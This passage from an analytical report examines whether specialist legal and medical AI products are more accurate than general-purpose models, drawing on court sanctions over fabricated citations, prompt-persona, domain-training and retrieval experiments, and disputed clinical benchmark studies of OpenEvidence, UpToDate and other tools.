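Court records are the best place to see overreliance on specialist products, because a judge may order a lawyer to explain what happened. For example, in *Lacey v. State Farm* (C.D. Cal., 2025), a federal insurance case, the plaintiff's lawyers filed a ten-page brief in which about nine of the 27 legal citations were wrong in some way. At least two of the cited cases didn't exist.

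The errors came from an outline by Trent Copeland, a senior lawyer on the team. In a sworn statement, he said he believed he had first used CoCounsel, which he knew from a training session at his firm, and Westlaw's AI tool. He had then searched briefly with Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. He didn't know whether one of the tools had given him false information or he had miscopied his research. The order attributes the errors to the use of AI tools but doesn't identify which of the three produced them. *Lacey* therefore shows that a lawyer who used specialist tools filed false citations, but those citations could all have come from Gemini.

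Copeland also didn't say that he had skipped the checks because the tools were made for lawyers. He knew the State Bar's guidance on AI and his duty to check sources. The lawyers at the second firm, K&L Gates, didn't know that he had used AI. One of them, Ryan Keech, said he hadn't doubted the citations because of his long experience with Copeland and his firm. So part of the overreliance in this case was on a trusted colleague, which a product's name can't explain. K&L Gates blocked its own lawyers from using specialist tools without training specific to the tool.

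The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) connects the errors to a specialist product more firmly. Steven Howe, a court-appointed lawyer with a 40-year career, had a staff member upload court documents to CoCounsel, which drafted his appeal brief. He then worked on the draft for six hours. The judges became suspicious when they saw the file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results". The brief cited real cases but contained three false quotations and misrepresented what two of the cases had decided. Howe conceded that AI had produced the false quotations and that he hadn't checked the draft adequately.

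Howe explained that he was unfamiliar with CoCounsel. The court replied that lawyers must understand how a tool can go wrong, "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". It refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. The judges evidently thought that a trusted provider might make a lawyer less careful, but Howe didn't say he had thought CoCounsel was safe, so his account doesn't establish that this happened to him.

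In another appeal, a lawyer did claim to have trusted her sources. Chief Judge Elrod's opinion in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026) describes a reply brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misrepresentations. The lawyer, Heather Hersh, first said she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases" that she believed were accurate. When the court pressed her, she named six sources, including the legal AI products Casetext and vLex. The court found her account misleading and fined her $2,500, but didn't determine which product had generated the quotations. A lawyer facing punishment has an obvious reason to blame a respectable source, so such statements are weak evidence of what the lawyer believed.

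*Beyond the Mirage*, by the New York State Bar Association, describes a New York case in which a junior lawyer used AI to write an argument, didn't verify it and falsely denied having used AI. The supervising lawyer believed the firm had recently acquired an AI-enhanced version of Westlaw. That belief might have made the supervisor less suspicious of the draft, but this is only a guess.

*Gharavi v. Google* (January 2026), listed in Charlotin's public database of court decisions on AI errors, is the closest example of a court accepting reliance on a specialist source as an explanation. A declaration cited a Wisconsin case that didn't exist, and the court attributed the mistake to reliance on Bloomberg Law, a legal research service. It imposed no sanctions because the conduct was neither reckless nor in bad faith. It is unclear from the database entry whether an AI feature of Bloomberg Law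 produced the citation.

### Why the court cases can't give a rate

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on content an AI made up, along with some in which AI use was only alleged. By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 decisions worldwide. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the 587 US entries that involved a lawyer.

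| AI tool recorded | US entries involving a lawyer |
|---|---|
| "Implied" | 321 |
| "Unidentified" | 145 |
| ChatGPT or another GPT model | about 57 |
| Claude | 14 |
| Copilot | 6 |
| Gemini | 5 |
| Perplexity | 3 |
| A product sold to lawyers | roughly 30 to 40 |

Only 117 of the 587 entries name a tool, and some name more than one. Products for lawyers appear in roughly 26 to 34% of those 117, but in only 5 to 7% of all 587. The first range would be too high if lawyers admit to using Westlaw more readily than ChatGPT. The second is probably too low, because some of the unnamed tools must have been legal products. The database has another 885 US entries from people who represented themselves, the most likely customers for a consumer "AI lawyer", but Vaquill didn't break those down by tool.

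*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (Pfefferkorn, 2025), an earlier count, found a named tool in 34 of 114 US cases involving lawyers. ChatGPT appeared in 18, Westlaw's tools in six, LexisNexis's in three and CoCounsel in one. The tools are hard to sort as specialist or general-purpose because the ChatGPT total includes Ghostwriter Legal, a specialist product that runs on ChatGPT. The three LexisNexis cases also weaken Smyth's argument, which uses fake-citation cases from the same database to warn lawyers about general-purpose AI.

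These counts can't show which kind of tool leads to more false citations per filing, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with each. If lawyers had prepared 400,000 filings with legal products and 100,000 with ChatGPT, the 35 cases for legal products would amount to about 9 per 100,000 filings, and the 57 for ChatGPT to 57 per 100,000. If the numbers of filings were reversed, the rates would be 35 for legal products and about 14 for ChatGPT.

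Even a correct rate wouldn't measure reliance. A false citation gets into the database only if the tool produces it, the lawyer misses it and a court then notices it and writes about it. For each tool, roughly,

cases per filing = chance of a false citation in the draft × chance that the lawyer misses it × chance that a court reports it

The share of filings with false citations depends on how often the product makes them up and how often lawyers miss them, and only the second is overreliance. Suppose a legal product puts a false citation into 5% of drafts and lawyers miss it 40% of the time, while a general chatbot does so in 20% of drafts and lawyers miss it 10% of the time. Both would lead to false citations in 2% of filings, although lawyers using the legal product would be four times as likely to miss a false citation when the draft contained one.

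## Tests of what prompts, training and retrieval change

Experiments can show how often a tool itself makes mistakes, which court records cannot. Researchers give a model the same questions with and without one change, such as an expert persona, and compare the answers.

### Expert personas in the system prompt

The easiest way to make a specialist product is to write something like "You are an experienced lawyer" in the system prompt. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such sentences help models answer factual questions. It tried 162 personas, 112 of them occupations, on nine open-weight models. The 2,410 multiple-choice questions came from MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark, and covered 26 subjects, including law and medicine. Most personas made no significant difference to accuracy compared with using none, some lowered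 it, and none significantly raised it. Models were only about 0.4 percentage points more accurate with a persona that matched the subject, such as a lawyer for a law question, than with one that didn't.

Personas did change individual answers. Choosing the best of the 162 personas for each question would have raised accuracy considerably, but automatic methods of choosing did little better than picking at random. Part of that potential gain is probably luck, because if personas change uncertain answers at random, at least one of 162 attempts will usually be right.

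Later tests measure accuracy separately from tone, format and willingness to answer. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* that MMLU accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a short one and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, a small model correctly calculated the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice, but got it wrong when told to act as a mathematician.

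Another language model scored answers to open-ended tasks out of 10. Long personas raised scores in five of eight categories, including by 0.65 points for extracting information and 0.60 for science and engineering, but lowered the coding score by 0.65. Hu and colleagues think the science persona added no knowledge but led the model to format its answers in a way the judging model scored higher. On one benchmark, a "Safety Monitor" persona also raised the refusal rate for harmful requests from 53.2% to 70.9%.

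*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini on 1,140 open-ended questions in six fields. The model answered each question with no role, with a general expert role, and with a role that software had picked to suit the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each answer from 1 to 5 and was not told which prompt had produced it.

| Quality | No role | General expert | Role picked for the question |
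|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.05 | 4.01 |
| Depth of expertise | 3.64 | 3.82 | 3.92 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.72 | 4.55 |
| Safety | 4.69 | 4.63 | 4.81 |

The roles made answers seem more expert and harder to follow, but no more accurate. If users take depth as a sign of accuracy, a role could lead them to rely more on answers that are no more accurate. The selected roles had the best overall average in medicine and psychology, while the model without a role did best in law and finance. These scores come from another language model, which may miss errors that a doctor or lawyer would catch.

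A persona can have a much larger effect on accuracy when the task requires judgement. In *The Persona Paradox* (2026), Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues told five medical models that they were emergency doctors or nurses. The models recommended that each patient stay at home, seek routine care or go to the emergency department. Accuracy rose by up to about 20 percentage points for 1,466 emergency patients with a suspected stroke or mini-stroke, but it often fell, by about 10 points, for 201 routine cases.

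One likely reason is that the persona made the models choose "emergency" more readily. A model that sent everyone to hospital would show the same pattern without being any better at telling urgent cases from minor ones. An "AI nurse" with such a prompt might therefore do well in an emergency department and badly with the public, most of whom presumably have minor complaints. The effect of a particular wording is also hard to predict. Two of the models chose "emergency" more often when prompted to act as a "cautious" doctor than as a "bold" one, and two others did the opposite.

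### BloombergGPT and the problem of fair comparison

Training changes the model itself. In domain training, the model keeps learning to predict the next word, as it did in its original training, but on a large body of text from one field. Developers can also fine-tune a model on examples of a particular task with the right answers.

BloombergGPT, the best-known early example in finance, is a 50-billion-parameter model that Bloomberg built in 2023 using both financial and general text. It far outperformed three general models, GPT-NeoX, OPT-66B and BLOOM-176B, at judging whether financial text was positive or negative, according to *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025). The much larger BLOOM did better at picking out names in text. *Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents* (2026) concludes that BloombergGPT "proved that domain-specific models are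 more effective for financial tasks".

BloombergGPT's wins over its three rivals can't be attributed to financial training alone, because the four models also differed in size, design and general training data. All three rivals were older than ChatGPT, so the results didn't show how well newer general models would handle financial text. In May 2023, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* called that an "intriguing open question".

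A fairer test compares a specialist model with the exact model it was built from. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) reports this comparison for ten medical language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The table shows how often the specialist and the original each did significantly better, across all combinations of model and question set. In the first two rows, the models saw three worked examples before each question. In the last two, the researchers first fine-tuned both models on the task.

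| Test | Medical model better | No significant difference | Original model better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Clinical notes | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Medical knowledge, after fine-tuning both | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
| Clinical notes, after fine-tuning both | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |

Medical training helped consistently only on knowledge questions after fine-tuning, where the average gain was just 1.6 percentage points. Jeong and colleagues suggest that the original models may already have learned from much of the same medical text.

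These results depend on giving both models equally good prompts. Small changes in a prompt's layout can alter a model's score, and different models do best with different layouts. Suppose two equally capable models each score between 60% and 70% depending on the prompt. If researchers pick the prompt on which the medical model scores 70% and use it for both, the other will score about 65% on average, and medical training will seem to have added five points.

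Jeong and colleagues chose a prompt for each model separately, testing up to 110 combinations of layout and worked examples on practice questions and keeping the best. When the medical model Clinical Camel and the general-purpose model it was built from both used the prompt chosen for Clinical Camel, Clinical Camel won on 54.5% of the knowledge tests and lost on none. When each model used its own best prompt, Clinical Camel won on none and lost on 36.4%. Apart from the worked examples, the two models' prompts for one set of questions differed mainly in the punctuation around the words "Question" and "Answer".

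The test may also make the medical models look worse than they are, because answers in the wrong format counted as wrong. On knowledge questions without worked examples, the medical models won 9.0% of comparisons and lost 34.8%. When every model had to choose one of the listed letters, wins and losses were nearly equal, at 16.9% and 14.6%. So some medical models had apparently kept their medical knowledge but become worse at following instructions, which would still matter in a product.

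In 2026 research on newer models, training on medical text also brought little consistent benefit. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026) compared three medical models with general counterparts at extracting details from clinical text. One medical model was modestly better, one was slightly worse, and whether the third was better or worse changed when the researchers repeated the training. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026), a medically fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 did worse than its general counterpart on two tests of medical jargon and was more overconfident about specialist terms.

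Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, show how such a model could still impress people. They trained eight small models on German medical text and tested them repeatedly during training. A judging model's preference for the new answers reached 90% of its eventual gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens (word fragments), while accuracy on medical exams took 3.5 billion to reach the same point. Helpfulness, clarity and engagement stopped improving early, while factual quality kept rising. With so few models, the difference in speed could be chance (p = 0.06). But only two of the eight finished above their starting point on a separate test that used doctors' scoring criteria, so a model can sound more medical without giving better medical answers.

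### Where specialist training still helps

Specialist training works better when it gives a model something that public text doesn't contain. Google's MedGemma models are general Gemma 3 models trained further on medical questions and images. The table compares a small Gemma with the newer MedGemma 1.5 of the same size and with Gemini 3 Pro, a far larger general model. The scores are percentages from Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) and *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), which used slightly different prompts.

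| Test | Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 1.5 4B | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical exam questions (MedQA) | 50.7 | 69.1 | 95.1 |
| Harder medical questions (MedXpertQA, text only) | 11.6 | 16.4 | 78.2 |
| Pathology images | 37.1 | 70.0 | 59.1 |
| Diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs | 14.4 | 76.8 | 63.4 |
| Conditions in MRI scans | 51.1 | 64.7 | 55.5 |

On text tasks, medical training didn't come close to making up for the small model's size. The MedQA gain also overstates how much general medical knowledge the model acquired, because Google trained MedGemma on other MedQA questions. The first MedGemma of this size beat Gemma by 13.7 points on MedQA but by only 2.6 on MedXpertQA, which Google kept out of training.

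On these images, the small specialist beat the large generalist. Some of its advantage over Gemma may come from learning how to answer the test, since Gemma's 14.4% on the five-way eye disease question is worse than random guessing. But the first MedGemma also did much better than Gemma on chest X-rays from two collections that MedGemma hadn't trained on, with 48.1 and 50.1 against 32.6 and 32.0 on a score lowered by both missed findings and false alarms. However, *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) found that specialist models often did better than generalists on the kinds of images they had trained on but didn't generalise well to rare kinds.

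Hospital records are another kind of data that general models mostly lack. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested specialist models trained on a New York hospital system's records along with internet text. The models had to predict outcomes such as whether a patient would return within 30 days. Without further training, both specialist and general models did poorly on four of the five tasks. After fine-tuning on the tasks, a specialist with 1 billion parameters beat fine-tuned general models up to 70 times larger by 3.64 to 6.75 points, on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect predictions score 100.

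Fine-tuning can help with questions of taste. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), fine-tuned models judged management research pitches correctly 55.0 to 59.2% of the time, compared with 38.8% for the best general model and 41.6% for a majority vote of human experts. One of the fine-tuned models had only 4 billion parameters, so the advantage came from the training examples rather than from a more capable model.

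### How retrieval works and where errors enter

Retrieval leaves the model unchanged and gives it documents to work from. First, the maker splits the documents into passages. Software turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that passages about similar things get similar vectors. When a user asks a question, the software turns that into a vector too and compares it with the passages, typically using

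cosine similarity = (q · d) ÷ (|q| × |d|)

where q is the question's vector and d is the passage's. The result is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The software adds the highest-scoring passages to the prompt, and the model writes an answer that cites them.

The score measures similarity, not usefulness. If someone asks whether a drug is safe in pregnancy, a passage about giving that drug to children might score higher than a guideline that mentions the drug once in a long list. Even when the right passage is in the prompt, the model can overlook it, misread it, or cite it for a claim it doesn't support. The model can also cite something that wasn't in the search results.

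In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) measured several of these errors separately. They put 100 questions from real patients and 100 exam-style cases to GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, with and without retrieval. The search returned 16 passages per question from sources such as PubMed, clinical guidelines, textbooks and Wikipedia. Eighteen medical experts checked the passages, citations and answers.

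| Error | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passages that were irrelevant | 78% | 78% (same search) |
| Relevant passages that the model didn't cite | 51% | 73% |
| Cited passages that were irrelevant | 59% | 57% |
| References from outside the search results | 10% | 38% |
| Share of those outside references that nobody could verify | 13% | 77% |

For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages was relevant. Multiplying the last two rows gives the share of all references that were unverifiable, which was about 1% for GPT-4o and 29% for Llama.

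Most statements with an irrelevant citation were still correct. When GPT-4o cited an irrelevant passage, 95.2% of its statements were correct, compared with 97.1% when the passage was relevant. The difference was larger for Llama, at 85.5% against 93.8%. GPT-4o probably drew the facts from its training and added a citation that didn't support them, so a user who opens the source may reject a correct answer.

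### The same model with and without retrieval

Overall, retrieval made the answers slightly worse. The share of GPT-4o's answers with no factual error fell from 68.0% to 62.0%, and Llama's fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. GPT-4o's drop was 12 answers out of 200, so some of it may be due to chance. On the full set of exam-style questions that the 100 cases came from, GPT-4o's accuracy barely changed (71.1% to 70.5%), while Llama's fell from 49.4% to 45.8%.

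Kim and colleagues then trained a filter to remove irrelevant passages and used the model's first answer to write a better search query. With both changes, Llama beat its score without retrieval by up to 12 percentage points on one benchmark and 8.2 on another. GPT-4o gained up to 3.4 and 6.6 points on the same two, but didn't improve on three easier ones where it already scored above 86%. These are the best results from six settings for the number of retrieved passages, so a developer who had to choose the setting in advance might gain less.

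The experiment tests one search system and two older models, so a current product with a well-kept database could do much better. Its exam questions also mostly cover settled knowledge that a model may have learned in training. Retrieval should help most with information too new to be in the training data, such as a new drug or last month's court ruling, provided that the maker keeps the database up to date. Kim and colleagues cite a test in which six leading models did poorly on questions about newly approved drugs.

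### What a buyer can infer from a feature list

In the invented example from the first section, technical changes would have to raise the weaker product's accuracy by nearly 6 percentage points before the specialist label helped users. Expert personas did not improve accuracy on factual questions. Training on medical text added 1.6 points on average, and only after fine-tuning on the task. Retrieval added more than 6 points for GPT-4o on only one of five benchmarks, and only when both repairs were used.

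A buyer who knows only that a product has an expert persona can expect a different style and perhaps longer answers. The persona itself is not worth paying for, because anyone can type the same persona instruction into a general chatbot.

"Trained on medical data" is more informative if the seller also describes the data. Millions of labelled scans or a hospital's own records could substantially improve a model's performance on tasks that use them. More journal articles probably won't help much if the model has already learned from many of them. Even with a description of the data, the buyer still doesn't know which model the seller started from, and that can matter more than the training. On MedQA, MedGemma 1.5 scores 18 points higher than its general counterpart but 26 points lower than Gemini 3 Pro. A hospital might still choose MedGemma because the smaller model is cheap to run on the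 hospital's own computers, where patient data can stay.

Retrieval gives the buyer sources to check, and possibly more recent information. It doesn't guarantee that the search finds the right document or that the cited source supports the answer. A buyer can test this by asking twenty questions from their own work and opening every source. Asking a current general model the same questions would show whether the specialist product is more accurate.

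## Tests of products for doctors

Researchers have also tested finished medical products, which combine prompts, retrieval and any extra training. These tests can show whether doctors should rely more on a medical product than on a general chatbot. Their results have conflicted since June 2026.

### The NYU comparison

Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues, from NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin, compared two specialist products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general-purpose models. *Nature Medicine* published the study, *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, on 12 June 2026.

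The researchers used 500 MedQA exam questions and 500 items from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations, each with criteria that doctors wrote for a good reply. They also used 100 real queries that clinicians had typed into NYU Langone's internal version of GPT. Twelve doctors scored the answers to the real queries from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. Three of them scored each answer, without knowing which system had written it. The MedQA and HealthBench scores below come from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. The real-query scores come from the journal's *Peer Review File*, which contains the reviewers' reports and the researchers' replies.

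| System | MedQA (% right) | HealthBench (out of 100) | Real queries (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |
| Google AI Overview | Not tested | Not tested | 3.27 |

Claude beat OpenEvidence on MedQA by three questions out of 500, which could easily be chance. On HealthBench, every general model scored at least 14 points higher than both specialist products. On the real queries, all 12 doctors ranked the general models above the specialist products, and Google's free search summaries did about as well as the specialist products. No system produced significantly more harmful or made-up content than the others.

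UpToDate refused to answer 19% of the real queries, while OpenEvidence and the three general models refused 1 to 3%. UpToDate's average score therefore depends heavily on how the doctors scored refusals. If they gave each refusal the minimum of 1, UpToDate's other answers must have averaged about 3.68, slightly above Gemini's overall score. A refusal is also less dangerous than a wrong answer, because a doctor who gets one knows to look elsewhere.

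OpenEvidence scored lowest on clarity, at 2.84, and the researchers concluded that "its weakness was communication, not knowledge". The doctors' written comments on low-scoring answers only partly support this. Of the 52 problems they noted in OpenEvidence's answers, 13 were poor organisation and only four were factual errors, but 15 were incomplete clinical content and 12 were omissions of safety-critical information. They noted two to four safety-critical omissions for each general model. Comments were optional, so these counts are rough.

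### Testing the objections

OpenEvidence accused the researchers of "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest and irredeemable methodological flaws", as Spichak reported, and asked the journal to retract the paper. The journal's reviewers had already raised several of the methodological objections.

One objection was that MedQA and HealthBench are public, so the general models may have seen the answers in training. *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026) reports that Daniel Nadler, OpenEvidence's founder, said his company had chosen not to train on them. The researchers added the real queries in response to the reviewers. Those queries had never been public, and the general models still did better, so leaked answers can't explain the whole result, though they may have inflated the MedQA and HealthBench scores. OpenEvidence still uses MedQA.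 *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reports that its new Darwin model became the first to score 100% on the test in September 2026.

The general models also had the advantage of being tested later. The *Peer Review File* shows that the researchers collected the MedQA and HealthBench answers from OpenEvidence in September 2025 and from UpToDate in November. They queried the general models, including a version of GPT-5.2 dated December 2025, in February 2026. The test on real queries was the only one they ran on every system in the same month.

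The HealthBench grading is also open to question because GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which graded the answers by majority vote, were also the models being tested. Peter Bonis, chief medical officer of the company that owns UpToDate, told Palmer that AI graders "tend to reward family resemblance". After a reviewer pressed them on this, the researchers agreed to treat the doctors' ratings as their primary evidence and HealthBench as supplementary.

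However, AI graders don't always favour general models over specialists. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three general models judge anonymous answers. The AI judges generally rated OpenEvidence's answers the best, as doctors did, although GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own.

Fluent writing may also have influenced the doctors' ratings. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, told Spichak that the rating system would favour general models because they are more conversational. If the real-query score is a plain average of the four qualities, OpenEvidence averaged about 3.37 on the three other than clarity. If Claude scored the same on all four, clarity accounts for roughly half of the 0.28-point gap between OpenEvidence and Claude. Clear writing could also have made answers seem more correct, but there is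 no way to tell from these figures.

A reviewer suggested matching the length or format of the answers. The researchers declined because layout is part of what doctors use. Leaving these differences in is reasonable when testing which product doctors prefer, but not when testing which gives the most accurate advice.

UpToDate called the sample "limited" and "non-reproducible", and this criticism is largely fair. The real queries came from one health system, and the researchers published examples and their scoring guide but not the full set. Keeping the queries private prevents companies from training on them, but it also means outsiders can't repeat the test. The queries also came from clinicians who had chosen to ask GPT, so they may be the kinds of questions that suit a general model.

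The researchers typed every question into the specialist products' websites by hand, but queried the general models through programming interfaces. A later study, *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), gives some support to the complaint that this was unfair. Every clinical product it tested both ways scored lower when the questions were typed in by hand, although the tests took place at different times. But doctors use the website or app, so the lower scores may be closer to what they experience.

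The alleged conflict of interest is harder to assess. OpenEvidence claimed that the NYU researchers had asked for access to its programming interface to build a competing product, and that the paper "coincidentally appeared" after the company refused. Eric Oermann, the senior author, told Spichak that the team had disclosed relevant interests in line with institutional and journal policies and stood by the study. He declined to comment further.

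According to TechTarget, the researchers recommend that hospitals develop their own models, so any in-house project would be relevant to readers whether or not the rules required its disclosure. The doctors didn't know which system wrote each answer, so such a project could hardly have affected their ratings directly, but it could have affected which products and questions the researchers chose.

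### A test on OpenEvidence's own questions

Palmer reported that OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers about a new comparison three days after the NYU paper came out. Feng and colleagues published the results as a preprint less than two weeks later. The study used 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence during one week in June 2026, lightly reworded by an AI model. The 149 participating doctors compared pairs of anonymous answers to questions in their own specialties. The answers came from OpenEvidence and three general models that could search the web: Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5.

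For each pair of systems, the researchers calculated

win difference = share of comparisons won − share of comparisons lost

and averaged it over a system's three opponents. A system that always won would score 100, and one that won and lost equally often would score 0. The table shows the results for accuracy.

| Comparison | OpenEvidence | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
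| Main analysis | 24.7 | −1.5 | −2.1 | −21.1 |
| HealthBench questions instead | 14.1 | −9.1 | −2.9 | −8.0 |
| Only doctors without an OpenEvidence account | 22.6 | −3.6 | −4.6 | −16.2 |
| Only cases where the system's answer was the shorter one | 17.2 | −20.9 | −25.5 | −23.2 |
| Counting only "much better" as a win | 9.6 | 2.8 | 0.2 | −12.6 |

OpenEvidence came first every time, so neither longer answers nor its existing users can explain the whole result. Many of the preferences were mild, though. Against GPT-5.5, OpenEvidence won 45.0% of the accuracy comparisons and lost 14.7%, and the doctors considered the remaining 40% or so equal.

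OpenEvidence's largest lead in the main analysis, 38.8 points, was for the authority of its sources. But these doctors saw only the text of the answers, without the citations, so they must have judged the sources from the wording, such as a mention of a guideline. This suggests that answers can impress doctors by sounding well sourced, even when the doctors can't check the sources.

OpenEvidence helped design the data collection, supplied the questions, emailed the survey and paid the doctors. None of the researchers is affiliated with the company, and Feng analysed the results without knowing which system was which. Only 149 of the 12,000 doctors OpenEvidence emailed completed the evaluation. Doctors who respond to such an email may like the company's style of answer even if they have no account. But the researchers published all the questions, answers and ratings, so outsiders can check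 this result more thoroughly than the NYU one.

### How often the advice could cause severe harm

Wu and colleagues tested management plans instead of answers to short questions. Their NOHARM benchmark contains 100 cases based on messages that primary care doctors at Stanford sent to specialists, plus 1,000 variants with extra details that shouldn't change the advice. Expert doctors rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, and software checked which ones each AI recommended. An AI made an error if it recommended something harmful or omitted something the patient needed.

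In the first version of NOHARM, from December 2025, specialist and general systems performed about equally well. AMBOSS LiSA, a specialist product, made 11.9 severe errors per 100 cases, compared with 11.8 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 14.5 for GPT-5, according to PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors*. A reviewer of the NYU paper called the NOHARM result a very narrow win for a specialist model.

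The July 2026 revision tested four specialist products, from OpenEvidence, Doximity, AMBOSS and Glass Health, and showed a much clearer difference. Palmer reported that the specialist products' advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the general models. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. Lazarus (2026) reported in *A new medical AI study found the same flaw* that the general models included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, both newer than those in the NYU test.

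Part of the specialist products' advantage came from their instructions. When Wu and colleagues asked for a complete plan, the general models improved and the specialist products got worse, probably because their system prompts already contained similar instructions. The specialist products still did better as a group under every kind of prompt. A doctor using a general model can therefore close some of the gap, but apparently not all of it, by asking for diagnosis, treatment, counselling and follow-up.

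More than 80% of severe errors were omissions. The grading often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. This favours products that spell everything out, although a penalty for very long answers barely changed the rankings. Omissions are hard for users to notice, since nothing in an incomplete answer looks wrong and opening the citations wouldn't reveal what is missing.

Leaked answers are unlikely to explain this result. Wu and colleagues kept 70% of the cases private and trained two models on the public ones to see how leaked answers would affect scores. Both models scored almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones, and no product showed that pattern. US government agencies, Stanford and foundations funded the study. Some of the researchers have consulted for Google, but its models did worse than the specialist products, so those ties can't easily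 explain the result.

The specialist companies used the study in their advertising. Mullie (2026) announced a win for Doximity in *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study*, and AMBOSS announced in *Independent benchmark* (2026) that it "ranks #1 again". The differences between the four products' rates of severe harm were not statistically significant. According to Lazarus, OpenEvidence objected that Doximity had received a retest. Wu and colleagues disclose that one company asked them to repeat its manual test because it had been updating its system, and they published both scores.

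Doximity also promotes PeerCheck, in which doctors check AI answers against their sources. Lazarus writes that doctors review every answer, but Palmer writes that they review only a subset. Palmer's account is more plausible because doctors consult the chatbot while seeing patients.

### Why the results conflict

The NYU study and the preprint by Feng and colleagues both used HealthBench, so their results on it are the most useful to compare. In the NYU study, OpenEvidence scored at least 14 points below every general model. In the preprint, doctors judged OpenEvidence's answers to 187 HealthBench questions more accurate than the general models' answers. The two studies used different samples of HealthBench questions, but their opposite results can't be due simply to one study taking its questions from GPT users and the other from OpenEvidence users.

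The results likely differ in part because of the grading. In the NYU study, AI models checked each HealthBench answer against fixed criteria, while in the preprint, doctors chose between two answers. A doctor can prefer an answer even if it misses several criteria. OpenEvidence may also have improved between September 2025 and June 2026, and Feng and colleagues used its programming interface, which avoids errors in copying answers from the website.

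Oermann gave Palmer another explanation: NYU's doctors asked short questions, while the questions in the preprint were far longer. But the 20 sample questions that Feng and colleagues printed are each one sentence or shorter, such as "Management of pelvic inflammatory disease". Without the full NYU set, outsiders can't tell whether length matters.

The kind of question matters. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) compared two medical systems with eight general models in November. The scores below are for four of the ten systems.

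| System | Standardised cases | Rank | Real-world cases | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 0.363 | 7 | 0.447 | 1 |
| Baichuan-M4 (medical) | 0.658 | 1 | 0.374 | 2 |
| Kimi-K3 (general) | 0.442 | 4 | 0.345 | 3 |
| Qwen3.8-Max (general) | 0.448 | 3 | 0.213 | 9 |

Qwen outscored OpenEvidence on the standardised cases but scored less than half as high as OpenEvidence on the real-world ones. Exam results such as Darwin's 100% on MedQA may therefore be a poor guide to how a product handles a real patient.

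The newer evidence favours the leading specialist products on real clinical questions. Two of the three more recent tests had no reported company role in their design, and all three used either newer versions of OpenEvidence or a wider range of products than the NYU study. The NYU study's results on real queries remain the main evidence against them, because the ratings were blind and the study tested every system in the same month.

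These results don't apply to every product with a medical name. UpToDate did no better than Google's free summaries on the NYU queries and doesn't appear in the revised NOHARM results. Nadler told Palmer that OpenEvidence would give researchers access "case by case", and Doximity's chief executive said his company would be "selective". If companies agree mainly to tests they expect to do well on, published results will make specialist products look better than they are.

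### What doctors do with the advice, and what happens to patients

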